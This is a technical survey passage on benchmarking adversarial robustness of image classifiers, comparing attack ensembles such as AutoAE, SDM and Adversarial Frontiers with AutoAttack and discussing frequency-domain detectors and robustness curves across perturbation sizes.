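Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) introduces AutoAE, which automates the choice. The user supplies a pool of attacks, a model and some labelled images. AutoAE then builds the ensemble by repeatedly adding the attack and iteration count that break the most additional images per iteration.

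Suppose attack P breaks 300 images in 100 iterations, Q breaks 400 in 200, and R breaks 150 in 100. P goes in first because it breaks the most images per iteration, three. If P has already broken 280 of the images Q breaks and 50 of those R breaks, then Q would add 120 images in 200 iterations and R would add 100 in 100. R goes in next because it adds more new images per iteration, although Q breaks far more images on its own.

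As the ensemble grows, fewer images are left for another attack to break. Liu, Peng and Tang use this to prove that AutoAE's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best that any ensemble from the same pool could reach in the same number of iterations. This guarantee is too loose to be of much practical use. If the best ensemble broke 40% of the images, AutoAE's would be guaranteed to break only about 25%. The guarantee also applies only to the model and images used to build the ensemble.

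Liu, Peng and Tang built one attack ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each with at most 1,000 iterations, using two CIFAR-10 networks that ranked far below the best. They ran these ensembles unchanged on 45 leading defences and found lower robust accuracy than the best known figure on 29. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under the ℓ∞ limit, all but one of the reductions were below 0.1 points. On five ImageNet models, they ranged from 0.18 to 1.44 points. However, the ImageNet comparison used RobustBench's published figures rather than a fresh run of AutoAttack, and Melamed and colleagues found that newer software versions slightly change the ImageNet results.

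Two of AutoAE's results are hard to believe. One ℓ2 model's robust accuracy dropped by 3.28 points, while no other ℓ2 model's dropped by more than 0.04. An ensemble built for the leading CIFAR-10 network reportedly cut its robust accuracy to 46.3%, where the general ensemble had left 66.53%. A 20-point gain from recombining existing attacks would have attracted wide attention, yet the CIFAR-10 ranking still listed that network at 66.56% in April 2026.

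### Attacking the probability margin

Newer work replaces the loss that the attack maximizes. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of cross-entropy, which rises whenever the probability of the correct class falls, even if no single wrong class overtakes it. In one of the paper's examples, an altered image had 30.25% for the correct class and 20.24% for the best wrong class, so the attack failed with a loss of 1.196. Another altered version of the same image had 34.74% for the correct class and 57.45% for a wrong one, so it fooled the model despite its lower loss of 1.057.

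SDM therefore tries to maximise the highest wrong probability minus the correct one. It first lowers the correct class's probability, then in later stages also pushes down the second-, third-, fourth- and fifth-highest probabilities in turn, so that more is left for the leading wrong class. Xie and colleagues had already used the same difference as a loss in 2024. They show that its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one that moves away from the correct class and one that moves towards the best wrong class:

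$$\nabla_x(p_{\max}-p_y) = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x\log p_{\max}$$

Like the cross-entropy gradient, this sum vanishes when the model is almost certain of the correct class, a problem that the DLR loss avoids.

On eight adversarially trained networks, SDM's success rate averaged 0.25 points below AutoAttack's, with 15–20% of the computation. On Swin-L with ImageNet, SDM reached 70.31% in 3.12 hours, while AutoAttack reached 70.52% in 111.92 hours. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack raised the average success rate on the eight networks by 0.41 points. That is a larger gain than other attacks have shown on ordinary models, but Liu, Hu and colleagues trained these networks themselves and had tuned SDM's settings partly on the same kinds of network. A test on the RobustBench models would make the result easier to judge.

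### How much AutoAttack misses on ordinary models

Several of these attacks have met the same RobustBench networks, all of them adversarially trained in fairly ordinary ways:

| Network | AutoAttack | Adaptive Auto Attack | AutoAE | MALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, record holder of 2020 | 65.88% | 65.78% | 65.83% | – |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 59.53% | 59.42% | 59.38% | – |
| CIFAR-10, MART (a variant of adversarial training) | 56.29% | 56.20% | 56.20% | – |
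| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 with additional images | 36.88% | 36.86% | 36.86% | 36.81% |
| CIFAR-100, LBGAT (another variant) | 30.20% | 30.12% | 30.13% | – |

The new attacks differ in how they choose targets, starting points and budgets, but they give robust accuracies within 0.05 points of one another and at most 0.15 points below AutoAttack's. If a better gradient search could find many adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses, these attacks should have found more of them, and their results should have varied more.

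Some of the differences between attacks are no larger than chance could produce. On one CIFAR-100 network, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured a robust accuracy of 38.81% with targeted APGD alone and 38.84% when they combined it with another attack. Adding an attack can't raise robust accuracy, so the random starting points must account for a difference of at least three images. MALT lowered the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-100 entry from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image.

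In RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking, AutoAttack's figure is also the best known one for 34 of 38 models. For three of the other four, the difference is at most 0.11 points, and for the fourth, MeanSparse, it is 2.53. The ranking somewhat overstates the agreement because it leaves out many small improvements. For instance, it still lists 29.33% for a second LBGAT network, although Adaptive Auto Attack had reduced that figure to 29.18%.

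This evidence is limited because the attacks that need less compute follow the same gradients as AutoAttack. When a model's gradients are wrong, all of these attacks can give similar figures that are too high, as happened with MeanSparse. In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's tests, the robust accuracy of its CIFAR-100 version was 44.51% under targeted APGD and 44.31% under the best combination of targeted APGD with an untargeted attack. Both are more than two points above the corrected figure from APGD with BPDA.

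## Whether robustness at one perturbation size is enough (2021–2026)

The attacks that need less computation agree closely with AutoAttack on ordinary robust networks, but all of these attacks measure robust accuracy at a single perturbation size, ε. Some critics object to this measure, either because changes of 8/255 are so large that a simple detector can find them or because robust accuracy at one size is a poor guide to robustness at other sizes.

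### Detecting AutoAttack's images

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 alters images to an unrealistic degree. Their evidence comes from a detector that Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) introduced in *SpectralDefense*. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, to measure each pattern's strength in each colour channel. An attack's changes look random pixel by pixel, but they alter these strengths systematically, so a simple classifier can learn to separate attacked images from unaltered ones. The detector has two versions: the image detector, which uses only the picture, and the layer detector, which applies the same transform to values inside the network.

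Lorenz and colleagues attacked WideResNet-28-10 networks that had no adversarial training. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector. For example, if an attack fools the network on 90% of images and the detector misses 10% of those, the success rate under detection is 9%. The table compares AutoAttack at 8/255 with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network. Without a detector, both attacks fooled the network on every image.

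| Dataset | AutoAttack, image detector | AutoAttack, layer detector | DeepFool, image detector | DeepFool, layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 53.3% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels wide | 11.0% | 0.3% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels wide | 0.7% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 46.7% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces, by hair colour), 32 pixels wide | 21.7% | 9.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| CelebA-HQ, 128 pixels wide | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.7% | 56.3% |

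DeepFool's rates are close to 50% because the detectors did no better than chance. AutoAttack's rates do not include false alarms. On the 128-pixel ImageNet images, the image detector's published score implies that it also rejected about a third of the unaltered images. The layer detector rejected only about 3%.

These results mostly reflect one of AutoAttack's four attacks, APGD with cross-entropy. It fools an undefended network on nearly every image, so few images were left for the later attacks, and APGD does not minimize the size of its changes. An earlier workshop paper, *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021), tested the four attacks separately on CIFAR-10. It measured detection with the F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. The image detector scored 94% on APGD with cross-entropy and 91% on targeted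 APGD, but only 64% on Square Attack and 60% on FAB.

Lorenz and colleagues also tested smaller perturbations and concluded that other attacks beat AutoAttack when a detector is used, even at AutoAttack's best ε, but this depends on the detector. At ε = 1/255, AutoAttack still fooled the 128-pixel ImageNet network on every image. It escaped the layer detector on 6.7% of the images and the image detector on 47.3%, which is close to DeepFool's rate.

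Their other argument is that results on small images may not carry over to large ones. The clearest support comes from AutoAttack's results without a detector. At ε = 1/255, it fooled the CelebA-HQ network on 27.7% of images at 32 pixels, 69.9% at 64 pixels and 98.0% at 128 pixels. As in the linear model that motivated FGSM, small changes add up over more pixels, so the same ε gives the attacker more power on a larger image.

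### An attacker who knows about the detector

In these tests, the defender trained the detector on the same attack it would face, while the attacker ignored the detector. Harder and colleagues leave open how their method would fare against an attacker who knows about it, and there seems to be no published test. Earlier detectors did badly against such attackers. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) reports that an attack that took the paper's detector into account succeeded 67.37% of the time on MNIST, and that Carlini and Wagner's attacks of this kind on seven other detectors succeeded on almost every image.

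The Fourier detector has no obvious protection against this. Its pattern strengths have usable gradients, so if the final classifier does too, an attacker can lower the detector's score and raise the network's loss in the same steps. Some versions end in a random forest, which has no gradient, but the attacker could approximate it or search by querying the detector. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) presents another frequency-based detector, which chooses its features at random with a secret key to hinder such an attacker.

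Robust accuracy does not depend on how easy a change is to spot, which is another problem with the objection. An image counts as robust only if no permitted change causes a mistake. A network with a detector is a different system, and testing it requires changes that fool both parts. AutoAttack does not search for such changes, so its low success rate against the combined system is weak evidence that the system is robust.

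Lorenz and colleagues show that ordinary networks fail at perturbation sizes (ε) far below 8/255, and that an ε chosen for small images may not suit large ones. Both findings are reasons to test more than one size.

### Robustness as a curve

Let d*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes a model misclassify image x, or zero if the model already misclassifies it. The robustness curve gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation size:

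$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \text{share of test images with } d^{*}(x) > \varepsilon$$

A model's robust accuracy curve starts at its accuracy on unaltered images and can only fall as ε grows. RobustBench fixes one ε per ranking, so it compares models at a single point on their curves. If two models' curves cross, which one ranks higher depends on the ε chosen.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found such crossings among small CIFAR-10 networks attacked with PGD. Converted from error rates, their results for three training methods are:

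| ε (ℓ∞) | Adversarial training | Training on a provable bound | Adversarial training with wider margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% |

Adversarial training gives the most robust of these networks at 1/255 and the least robust at 4/255 and 8/255. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) compared two better-known defences and found that TRADES had higher robust accuracy than the network of Mądry and colleagues at ε = 0.05, but lower at 0.15.

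Before AutoAttack was published, Carlini and colleagues recommended plotting accuracy against perturbation size in their 2019 guidelines, and *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing single-size measures with such curves. Few researchers followed the advice. Risse and colleagues examined 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results for only one size and five for a handful.

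### Tracing the curve in one run

An attack with a fixed ε, such as PGD, only tests whether it can break an image at that size. To plot accuracy against ε, a tester has to repeat the attack at many sizes or run a binary search for each image. The binary search takes five runs to narrow the smallest successful ε from a range of 32 brightness steps to a single step.

A minimum-norm attack, such as FAB, returns the size of the smallest adversarial change it found for each image, so the tester can get robust accuracy at any ε by counting the images whose distance is greater than ε. If the distances for five images are 0, 3, 4, 7 and 10 steps, robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 2, 60% at ε = 3, 40% at ε = 5 and 20% at ε = 8. Like a single robust accuracy, the resulting curve is an upper bound, because the attack may have missed smaller changes.

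### AttackBench: how close an attack comes to the best known

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each attack could use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks that need a fixed ε, the benchmark searched for the smallest ε at which they succeeded.

For each image, they take the smallest distance that any attack found. These distances form the curve of an imaginary best attack, which reaches zero at some size ε₀. If A is the area under an attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve, the attack's optimality on that model is

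$$\xi = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

(The published formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ(0), evidently a misprint.) An attack scores 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀, which leaves the curve flat at ρ(0), and 1 if it matches the best known distance on every image. Its overall score is the average over the models.

In the five-image example, suppose other attacks lower the best known distances to 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Then ε₀ is 8 and ρ(0) is 0.8, so ρ(0)ε₀ is 6.4. The area under a curve equals the average distance, with anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀, so A is 4.4 for the attack and A* is 4.0 for the best known distances. The attack therefore scores (6.4 − 4.4)/(6.4 − 4.0), or 83%. A test at ε = 5 would not have revealed the shortfall, because both curves are at 40% there.

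Under the ℓ∞ norm, targeted APGD scored highest on both datasets, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. No attack reached 100%, which supports combining several. Scores also depended on the software. On ImageNet, untargeted APGD scored 97% in one public library but 39.1% in its original code, where the default loss was cross-entropy instead of DLR.

### Adversarial Frontiers: building the ensemble

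Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use this index to build attack ensembles that trace whole curves. They choose from seven minimum-norm attacks, of which six work under ℓ2 and three under ℓ∞. The one new attack is a version of APGD that gives each image its own ε. It uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, shrinking ε after a success and enlarging it otherwise. Each attack can run untargeted or target any of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and most can also restart from five random points. A single run can use up to 1,000 passes (called queries in the paper).

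The attack frontier is the curve obtained by running the entire pool and keeping the smallest distance for each image. Because that is expensive, a greedy procedure decides how many queries each run deserves. It starts with none and repeatedly makes the increase with the largest

$$\frac{\text{gain in average optimality}}{\text{queries added}}$$

The increase can go to a new attack or to one already in the ensemble. AutoAE follows a similar greedy rule, but it counts the images successfully attacked at a single perturbation size ε.

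Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model. They saved ensembles at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller one, so a tester can start with the smallest and extend the same run. Under ℓ∞, the smallest ensemble uses 2,400 queries for the new APGD with the DLR loss, 800 for the same attack with cross-entropy and 800 for FMN, another attack.

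### Comparison with AutoAttack

AutoAttack doesn't report the smallest perturbation that fools a model on each image, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation sizes on each model and joined the results with straight lines. They compared optimality over the whole curve and, separately, robust accuracy at the usual ε for each norm. The table shows how many of the 13 held-out models the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack on. The ℓ1 norm measures the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

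| Norm | Comparison | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Whole curve | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ1 | Usual ε | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | Whole curve | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| ℓ2 | Usual ε | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | Whole curve | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| ℓ∞ | Usual ε | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The ensembles do best under ℓ2. At 12,000 queries, they left robust accuracy 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack did on average, and on one ImageNet network they left it at 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. But none of the 13 held-out models had been trained to resist ℓ2 attacks. Twelve had been trained for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ0, which counts changed pixels. The 17 models used to build the ensembles included four CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2. On these four, at ε = 0.5, AutoAttack either matched the largest ensemble or left robust accuracy 0.1 points lower. The ensembles' advantage therefore seems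 to occur mainly on models tested under a norm they were not trained for, and it gives little reason to doubt RobustBench's ℓ2 figures.

Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack still finds adversarial examples that the ensembles miss. At the usual ε, its robust accuracy was lower on eight of the 13 models even when the ensembles used 12,000 queries, and 0.2 points lower on average over all 13. The whole-curve results look better for the ensembles, but often by only a few tenths of a point. The straight lines may account for some of that advantage, because they lie above the true curve wherever it flattens out and so make AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it is.

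The ensembles' practical advantage is in the number of queries they need. On the held-out models under ℓ∞, AutoAttack used up to 6,691 queries per image at a single ε, whereas the ensembles produced an entire curve of similar quality with 4,000.

### Ranking defences without choosing ε

To rank models, Scionis and colleagues build a defence frontier. For each image, they take the largest of the distances that the ensemble found on the models. A model's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve divided by the area under this frontier. Suppose the distances for three images are 4, 6 and 2 on model A and 3, 9 and 3 on model B. The frontier is 4, 9 and 3, so A scores 12/16, or 75%, and B scores 15/16, or 94%.

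The area under a full curve is the average distance, meaning the average size of the smallest change that fools the model, so the DOI ranks models in the same order as that average. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended the mean or median distance as the best single number for attacks without a size limit.

The choice of ε affects many rankings. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. In the CIFAR-10 ranking under ℓ∞, a 2021 network by Gowal and colleagues comes third at 8/255, behind networks from 2023 and 2024, but first by the DOI, so its curve must cross both of theirs.

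The choice of norm matters even more. The same network ranks 16th of 20 under ℓ2. A network trained for ℓ1 ranks first under ℓ1 and third under ℓ2, but 16th under ℓ∞. A curve across perturbation sizes therefore still requires choosing a norm.

### What the frontier leaves uncertain

The attack frontier is only the best result from one pool of attacks, so an ensemble with an optimality of 99% nearly matches that pool but may not come close to finding the smallest possible changes. AutoAttack's better results under ℓ∞ show that the ensembles can miss adversarial examples at the usual ε.

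The larger gap is that every attack in the pool relies on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate models that mask their gradients. On such a model, all seven attacks could fail, and the ensemble would still score close to 100%. The framework could accommodate gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack, which AutoAttack includes, but the 2026 version has none.

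This also limits a shortcut they propose. They would reject a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new curve. But the established defence's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

The DOI also depends on the pool of defences. A new model that resists attacks on some images better than any earlier one raises the frontier and lowers every other model's score. Scionis and colleagues therefore fix the reference pool and publish it.

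Finally, the DOI gives equal weight to every perturbation size up to the one that breaks the most resistant image on any model. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, that range extends well beyond 8/255, because the best models still classify about two thirds of images correctly at that size. Large perturbations may change what an image shows. Risse and colleagues measured how close images of different classes come to each other under ℓ∞ and found minimum distances of 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. They expect accuracy and robustness to conflict once perturbations reach that distance, but the conflict starts at half of it, because an image midway between two images of different classes can be reached from both and can have only one label. Half the distance is about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 but only 9/255 for the traffic signs. A tester could end the curve before such sizes, but would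 then have to choose where, much as RobustBench had to choose ε.
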